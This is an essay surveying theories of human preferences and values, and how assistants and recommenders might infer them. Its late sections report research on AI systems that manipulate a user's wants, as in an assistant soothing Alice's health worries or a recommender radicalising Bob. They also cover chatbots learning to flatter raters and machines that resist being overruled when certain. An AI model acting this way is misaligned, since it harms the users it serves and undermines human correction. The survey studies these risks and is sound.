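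A person can also decide what to do by asking what kind of situation she is in, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in that situation. Or she might ask what her options are, what each would lead to, and which has the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues regard the second set of questions as a custom that people learn in places such as economics departments, where others approve of those who follow it. A person can therefore behave like a utility maximiser without having a built-in drive to maximise anything.

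Preferences result from this process. A woman who thinks "I'm the kind of person who likes rock music" has completed a pattern from her memories and what people around her like. This fits the finding that people who had defended a choice they never made became more likely to make it later. Leibo and colleagues also cite patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. When the right hemisphere prompted an action, the left, which controls speech, immediately produced a plausible but false reason for it.

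Bow making among the Hadza of Tanzania is good evidence that people can do something well without working out the consequences of each step. Expert makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in designing a bow, and many justified their choices by saying "it is the Hadza way". Yet they hunt successfully with these bows. The example is weaker evidence that people lack goals, because a hunter who copies his elders' design may still be doing so to get meat.

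Hunger is also difficult for the theory to explain. The example takes Alice's hunger and her liking for apples as inputs. The liking might come from earlier experience, but babies lick their lips at sweet tastes before they have absorbed any culture. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that they have less to say about people who have not yet acquired a culture. They also assume that adults who share a language and culture would complete most familiar patterns in much the same way, so that people differ mainly in their memories. But the twin studies suggest that genes account for some of the differences in what people value.

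### A language model trained on experiments

Nobody has tested the theory of appropriateness against utility models on a large collection of choices, but researchers have tested a language model trained on human behaviour. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced this model, Centaur, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain English, including the 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people made in them. They trained Llama, Meta's language model, to predict each choice from the instructions and everything that participant had done so far.

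Centaur's average error score was 0.44 on participants whose choices had been kept out of its training, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice a person actually made. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

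Centaur also did well on some tasks that were not in its training data. When a familiar game about spaceships became one about magic carpets, Centaur's error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the psychologists' model. When a choice between two slot machines became a choice between three, the errors were 0.42 and 0.98.

Musslick (2025) points out that a model can predict a person's next choice from her earlier ones and still fail to produce plausible behaviour on its own. Binz and colleagues ran this harder test on Centaur in three tasks, feeding it its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In one task it averaged about 54 points, compared with about 53 for people. Its behaviour also varied in the way people's does. In another task, some of its runs looked like planning and others like simply repeating choices that had been rewarded.

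Critics doubt that Centaur's success has much to do with understanding the tasks. Earlier choices can help predict the next one whatever the experiment is about, since someone who has pressed the same button six times will probably press it again. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the psychologists' models even when given no task, and that it did worse than them in other tasks when it couldn't see earlier choices. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* covers a similar criticism by Ding and Liu. It also quotes a scientist who noted that they had tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with its full context. Ding and Liu also did not address Centaur's success in new situations.

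Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. So a model can predict people's choices very well in the experiments it has learned from and still have a memory very different from theirs.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues object in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that Centaur contains no account of how people think. Any serious theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn to predict that result as easily as the opposite if the data contained it. An accurate prediction shows that behaviour has a pattern, but different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. For example, the rule for choosing between simple gambles makes exactly the same choices as multiplication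 would.

Centaur can still help researchers find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues asked another language model to describe what people were doing. It suggested that they picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur. (On a measure where lower is better, it scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5.)

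The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed. In all of them, people had sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the new rule scored 71.7. It predicts as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and anyone can read and criticise it.

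The method is older than Centaur. *Scaling up psychology via scientific regret minimization* describes using it on a large collection of moral decisions. With a big enough dataset, a model's worst errors may just be cases where people behaved unpredictably, so it is more useful to look at the errors that a better predictor avoided.

Centaur's success is weak evidence about people's final goals, because the experimenters usually set the goal. In the slot-machine experiments, for example, they tell participants to win as many points as they can. Most participants also came from rich Western countries.

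### Does pattern completion assume less?

Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory is simpler than utility theory. A utility model needs a mechanism for maximising and a utility function, which the modeller has to supply for each situation, whereas their theory needs only pattern completion. They say that if both explain the same behaviour, we should prefer the one that assumes less.

But this comparison leaves out what the network has learned. A simple version of prospect theory has only a few adjustable numbers. To make Centaur, Binz and colleagues left Llama's own numbers unchanged and trained a small extra set, equal to 0.15% of the total, but that is still about ten for every choice in the data. Orr and colleagues calculate 7,000 per choice, which is too high because it counts Llama's own numbers as adjustable. Llama had also already learned from a vast amount of text in which people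 describe what they and others want.

This text may hide the assumptions that the theory is supposed to avoid. Suppose every shopper in a town maximises a utility function. A network trained on the town's receipts could predict what people will buy without having a utility function for any of them. Its success wouldn't show that the shoppers lack one, since their maximising produced the pattern in the receipts.

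Leibo and colleagues have a good reply to part of this objection. People absorb a huge amount from their culture, so a realistic model of them may have to be large. One trained pattern-completer can also deal with funerals, shops and job interviews, while an economist might have to write a new utility function for each. But utility functions can also be learned from data, as Peterson and colleagues showed. The fair comparison is therefore between two simple mechanisms with learned contents, and the pattern-completer has far more learned content.

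The theory is also very flexible. Leibo and colleagues say that a model of Alice would have her eat a plate only if it included a memory such as "this plate is edible". If modellers can add such memories after seeing what she does, the theory becomes as empty as a utility model that redescribes outcomes after the fact.

Pattern completion therefore does not assume less than a utility function, though it may still be more useful. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues write in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that they don't claim to describe how people really are and that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness. By that standard, pattern completion's main advantage is that it allows preferences to change. For example, it can explain why a woman stops liking rock music and starts liking electronic music by pointing to changes in her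 friends and memories. A fixed utility function can explain this only if her skills or circumstances have changed. But theories in which people learn new wants from rewards and from one another can explain such changes too.

### Values in the way a person divides the options

All the models so far take a person's options as given. But at dinner time, a person has to decide which question to consider: what to cook, whether to go out, or whether to eat at all. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2025) argues that some of a person's values lie in how she divides up the possibilities.

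The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still thinks of a day as ending at sunset.

The question a person asks herself when choosing a meal can change what she eats, even if she likes each dish as much as before. Suppose she rates beef chilli 8, meatloaf 2, paneer curry 7 and macaroni cheese 5, and that she picks the category with the higher average, then her favourite dish in it. If she asks "meat or dairy?", meat averages 5 and dairy 6, so she picks dairy and has the curry. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy averages 7.5 and mild 3.5, so she picks spicy and has the chilli. Someone who knew only her ratings would expect her to have the chilli both times.

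A perfect reasoner would compare all four dishes and choose the chilli whichever question was asked. People can't compare everything, so they need categories. Aronowitz argues that these categories don't simply follow from what people currently want. Some come from language. When people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how the two languages describe movement. Other categories may be left over from values a person used to hold. Aronowitz knows of no study that has tested this, but it would make sense, because memories are slow to change and reorganising them takes effort.

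Masha's categories are less clearly values. She may just have a habit of asking the question, and she might not mind finding cheese in her beef sandwich. Aronowitz thinks Masha is ambivalent and could resolve this either by changing her categories or by caring about the old rule again. In a similar example, Zaid starts to notice what is good for birds because he makes plans with a brother who loves them. According to Aronowitz, this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds himself. But if he had picked up a habit of sorting people by their accents, it would be odd to say that the habit gave him a reason to care about accents.

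Even if the categories are only habits, they matter for prediction, because the same likes and dislikes can lead to different choices depending on which categories a person uses. They also matter for advice. Hamza cares about birds, but when he buys windows he thinks only about single or double glazing. He knows that a visible coating is the best way to stop birds from flying into the glass, but he doesn't think of it in the shop. A friend could help him a great deal just by asking whether he wants coated or uncoated glass.

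### Values that come from other values

People can often predict what a stranger wants in a situation the stranger has never considered. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. We can predict this without having seen the cousin avoid a scorpion, because we know that people value their health and that scorpions sting.

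In this account, the inputs are a person's basic values and her beliefs about what causes what, and the output is a value for any outcome:

value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference it makes to other things she values

Suppose Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and avoiding it a value of 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 30% without a vaccination and 10% with one. Vaccination then raises her expected value from −30 to −10, so it is worth 20 to her. If she learns that she is already immune, the vaccination is worth nothing to her.

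de Font-Reaulx argues that a utility function loses this information. It can show that Miriam values being vaccinated and values being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. An observer who saw her get the injection might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated. This is a fair criticism of a utility function that merely ranks outcomes. It is less fair to expected utility theory as a whole, which already keeps beliefs separate from utilities, as in the example of the sister and the penicillin.

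This is probably the most useful of the models for explanation and advice. It shows which wants would disappear if a belief changed, so a friend can see what to talk to Miriam about. It can also predict attitudes to things that have never happened, such as a new kind of disaster, where there are no past choices to go on. It works less well when people's wants don't follow their beliefs, as when someone keeps wanting a thing out of habit or doesn't want something that would clearly help.

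The model also assumes that people have final goals, because some things must have value for their own sake for other things to derive value from them. It doesn't explain how people get these goals. If a miser still wants money when it can no longer buy him anything he cares about, the formula fits only if money now has value for its own sake. Someone using the model would have to add that value by hand, and the formula has no rule for when to do so.

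## How can anyone tell what a person wants, or what is good for them?

Economists who assess a new road, officials who design a pension scheme and engineers who build automated assistants all need to know what people want. They mostly infer it from what people do, and they usually count it as a benefit when people get what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a design for an assistive machine that does both. The machine's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences. It is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is the person's behaviour.

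A person's choices may be poor evidence of what she wants, since the price she names for something can depend on a number she has just seen. And if her wants change, satisfying the ones she has today may leave her worse off by her own later standards. Inferring what people want from their choices, and what is good for them from what they want, would be fairly safe if everyone had one fixed set of final goals and chose well.

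### One set of choices, three explanations

Suppose a man has soup for lunch every day, although the canteen also serves salad. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that his behaviour can't establish that he likes soup more, however long anyone watches him. The paper models a person as a reward function, which represents how much he wants each outcome, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all his biases. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

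| Explanation | Reward for soup | Reward for salad | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational | +1 | −1 | Takes what he wants most |
| He is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | +1 | Takes what he wants least |
| He is indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes soup by rote |

All three explanations predict that the man will choose soup. Watching him for longer wouldn't show which is true, because each can be extended to fit whatever he does in other situations. Asking him doesn't help either, since his answer is just more behaviour to explain, and a perfectly anti-rational man would tell everyone that he loves soup. But anyone who wants to help him needs to know which explanation is true. If the canteen stopped serving soup, the rational man would be sorry, the anti-rational man would be better off, and the indifferent man wouldn't care.

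Scientists often choose the simplest explanation when several fit, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner and a reward function together determine everything the man does, so no explanation can be much shorter than a bare description of his behaviour. The third explanation is just such a description plus a note that he wants nothing, so it is about as simple as any explanation could be.

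A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For the students whose social security numbers affected what they would pay for a keyboard, it would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. Adding only a couple of minus signs would then turn the sensible explanation into its anti-rational opposite.

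The argument assumes a programming language in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. But even without this conjecture, we can't use simplicity to tell a person's wants from their exact opposites.

### Assumptions that narrow the field

Nobody thinks the man hates soup. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree with each other's judgments. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about one another, which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation.

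A common one in machine learning is that people make random mistakes but choose better options more often. For a choice between soup and salad, the usual formula is

P(soup) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × gap)),

where the gap is the utility of soup minus the utility of salad, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If a woman takes soup 73% of the time, then β × gap must be about 1. She might prefer soup by 1 with a β of 1, or by 0.5 with a β of 2. She might also prefer salad by 1 with a β of −1. Researchers rule out the last possibility by not allowing β to be negative, which is reasonable, but nothing in her choices told them to do so.

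This assumption leads to wrong conclusions when people's mistakes aren't random. If a woman means to go to the gym but forgets every evening, an observer will conclude that she doesn't want to go, and he will become more confident the longer he watches.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. This assumption helps explain why someone might forget the gym after a long day, and it makes what she decides after careful thought better evidence of what she wants. It may also exclude the anti-rational explanation, because someone who reliably did the opposite of what she wanted would not be using those resources sensibly.

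Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, explaining biases as efficient in the conditions in which people evolved. They thought this would be extremely difficult in practice and objected that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. That objection doesn't apply if we assume only that a person uses her attention sensibly for whatever goals she has. But we would still have to decide how much effort thinking takes her, and almost any mistake looks sensible if we assume it takes enough.

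Knowing something about the individual also helps. De Font-Reaulx imagines that Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If we know that Ben hates anchovies, the second explanation is more likely.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people make such judgements. In their experiments, one person chose between two ways of paying herself and a stranger, and another person predicted her choices and then saw them. Suppose she chooses 3 points each over 5 for herself and 1 for the stranger. She may be generous, or she may dislike inequality. Her next choice would separate these motives if the options were 3 points each, or 3 for herself and 5 for the stranger, because a generous person would give the stranger 5. The predictors did roughly what a good statistician would do, starting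 with a guess about people in general and adjusting it after each choice.

The study also shows that researchers who use a utility function with no separate term for generosity will mistake generosity for a dislike of inequality, even though their estimates may look perfectly stable. People can also agree about what others want and all be mistaken, as the predictors partly were in their starting guesses. They expected people to mind having less than a stranger more than having more, but the choosers tended to show the opposite.

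Assuming that people make many mistakes has a different drawback. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reports that earlier work found a machine has less reason to let a person overrule it if it is very certain what she wants and regards her as irrational.

### Correcting people's mistakes

Even someone who knew exactly what a person wanted might not know what was good for her. A mother who dies pushing her son out of a truck's path gets what she wants most, but she is hardly better off. De Font-Reaulx describes someone who wants to smoke only because he wrongly believes it is almost harmless, and leaves open whether a helper should give him what he wants or what he would want if he knew the truth.

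Many welfare economists choose the second answer and try to work out what people would want if they made no mistakes. Hausman calls this preference purification. In one version, researchers fit prospect theory to a patient's answers about medical risks, then replace the parts they regard as bias with the values that expected utility theory requires. The woman in the previous section counted losses double, so she refused a coin toss that would win her $60 or lose her $40. With losses and gains counted equally, the toss is worth 0.5 × $60 − 0.5 × $40 = $10, so the researchers would conclude that she really wants to take it. But if she minds losing money more than she enjoys winning it, they have corrected something that was not a mistake.

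Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this difficulty is general. They cite a 1990 experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12. It seems irrational for the price to depend on whether a student already has the mug, but we still can't tell which price is the mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that some cases are easier. If two companies supply identical electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one, she has almost certainly made a mistake.

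Their main target is the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who want policymakers to steer people towards options that would make them better off by their own judgement. In Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The manager is supposed to arrange the food so that customers take what they would choose if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

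Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is nearer the front. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but never makes an error of reasoning and never lacks willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him. He may still find that neither is better overall, and if so, he can take whichever is at the front without making a mistake. If someone insisted that he rank them, he would have to invent a ranking, and the manager would learn nothing about Joe from it.

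Infante and his co-authors conclude that purification assumes an inner rational agent, a part of each person that has consistent preferences and would act on them if ordinary psychology didn't interfere. They see no psychological reason to believe that such an agent exists. Their argument is strongest when a person's preferences are incomplete, as with the would-be clarinettist who couldn't rank law against music, because removing her errors would not give her a ranking.

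Hausman replied that purified preferences don't have to come from an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health but occasionally binges on sugar and regrets it right away. We can say that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, simply because that fits the rest of what she thinks and feels. *The Econ within or the Econ above* develops a similar defence. On this view, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes fitted together.

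This is a good answer for the woman who binges, because nearly everything else about her supports the same conclusion. It is less useful when a person could make their attitudes consistent in several ways. A man who wants to save for retirement but keeps spending his wages on travel could save more, or he could decide that he doesn't care so much about a comfortable old age.

### Relying on choice alone

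Bernheim describes the framework he and Rangel set out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008) as defining welfare directly by what people choose, rather than by their well-being or underlying objectives. Roughly, in this framework, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Details such as the position of food on a counter may affect what she chooses, but they don't count as part of the options.

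Infante and his co-authors describe a field experiment in which employees chose a free snack for the following week. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they were asked in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. Suppose one woman chooses an apple after lunch and a Mars bar in the late afternoon, but always takes a fresh apple over a bruised one. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks the fresh apple above the bruised one but doesn't rank it against the Mars bar, because her choice between those two depends on when she is asked.

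They call this the most discerning criterion that never overrules choice, and they allow economists to refine it by setting aside choices that a person made when she couldn't notice or properly process information. This refinement brings back some of the difficulty. If hunger clouded the woman's judgement, the economist should ignore her afternoon choice and treat the apple as better for her. But if the snack will arrive on a late afternoon, when she will be hungry again, perhaps she judged badly after lunch because she had forgotten what hunger is like, and the economist should treat the Mars bar as better.

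Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's approach can survive Sugden's criticism if economists rethink why they respect people's choices. If a choice deserves respect simply because a person made it, nobody has to prove that it reveals a hidden ranking. Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, goes further and puts people's opportunities before their welfare. He could judge the cafeteria by what it lets Joe choose from, without knowing whether Joe would be better off with cake or fruit. This approach is attractive for a cafeteria, but it gives little guidance to a doctor whose patient is unconscious.

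### When help changes what people want

So far, the person's wants have stayed the same while somebody tried to discover them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider helpers that can change those wants. In their main example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she asks for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she would have been horrified if she had foreseen this.

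The table gives invented scores to four things the assistant could do, as judged by Alice now, by Alice after the assistant has soothed her worries, and by Alice if she were well informed and had thought hard about how she wants to live.

| What the assistant does | Alice now | Alice once soothed | Alice after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all unhealthy food | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Soothes her worries and orders fast food | 0 | 10 | 3 |
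| Orders healthy food, with a burger on Fridays | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An assistant that follows Alice's present wants will refuse all unhealthy food. One that follows the wants she will have after soothing will order fast food, and one that follows her reflective wants will allow the Friday burger. The assistant can't wait to see which wants she ends up with, because she will give fast food a 10 only if the assistant soothes her.

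Siding with the present self would be the wrong rule for a student who takes a music class because she hopes to come to love music that bores her now, even though it seems safest in the previous case. The scores could follow the same pattern in both cases. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them if exposure turned him into a believer. They note that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. So we can't always tell from the scores alone which self should have authority.

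Following a person's wants from moment to moment doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a day of conspiracy videos is worth −100 to Bob before he believes them and 100 afterwards, and a day without them is worth 0. Over three days, showing him the videos scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they happen will make him a believer. Carroll and colleagues argue that video and article recommenders often have this incentive, because they learn from each click as it comes.

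A helper can also go wrong by following a person's earlier wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate the life. An assistant that still followed his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write, however miserable he became.

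Following what a person would want after reflection requires somebody to decide what counts as good reflection. For a choice such as having a child, a person may not be able to work out beforehand what she will come to care about, however long she thinks. Reflection may also leave a question open, as it could for the bus driver deciding whether her son would be doing well if he spent his life drumming.

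Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for an assistant and found that each could either encourage unwanted influence or make the assistant too cautious to be much use. One of their proposals lets the assistant act only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In the table, only the Friday burger passes this test. Bob has no such compromise, so the system should do nothing. That is sensible for Bob, but the same rule could stop a teacher from introducing a reluctant child to books.

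### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target for an assistant. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values such as honesty, beauty and health, and that a ranking leaves out why one option is better. They model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom may get stuck at the second stage. A utility function would not show this, because it assigns each option a number.

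They propose that a machine should instead meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant are those of a good assistant. A good assistant admits that it is unsure what a person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps her understand the options but doesn't pretend to know which is best. It lets her values grow and change without manipulating her, and it refuses to harm other people for her. With Alice, it might mention her earlier request and ask whether she has changed her mind, but it would not try to make her easier to please.

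The proposal is close to how people already help one another. A good teacher or nurse can help someone without a complete ranking of everything that person might want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers already use role standards without describing them that way. When developers train chatbots on human ratings, they usually ask raters whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy it. But Carroll and colleagues suggest that such training can teach chatbots to flatter their raters.

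A defender of preferences can object that a good assistant still has to find out what the person wants, which is the original problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this but treat it as a separate task from learning how to help. Their standards reduce the damage from a wrong guess, because an assistant that knows it may be wrong will ask before it acts. But the standards also require the assistant to distinguish healthy growth from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, found no simple way to do that.

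Somebody also has to set the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate them, partly because existing norms can be oppressive and can shape what people want. Negotiation gives people a say that they wouldn't have if a company or government set the standards alone. But oppressive norms can still influence the result, because people bring their existing values to the negotiation. A medieval serf who had come to value obedience for its own sake might have agreed with his lord that a good assistant would help him obey.
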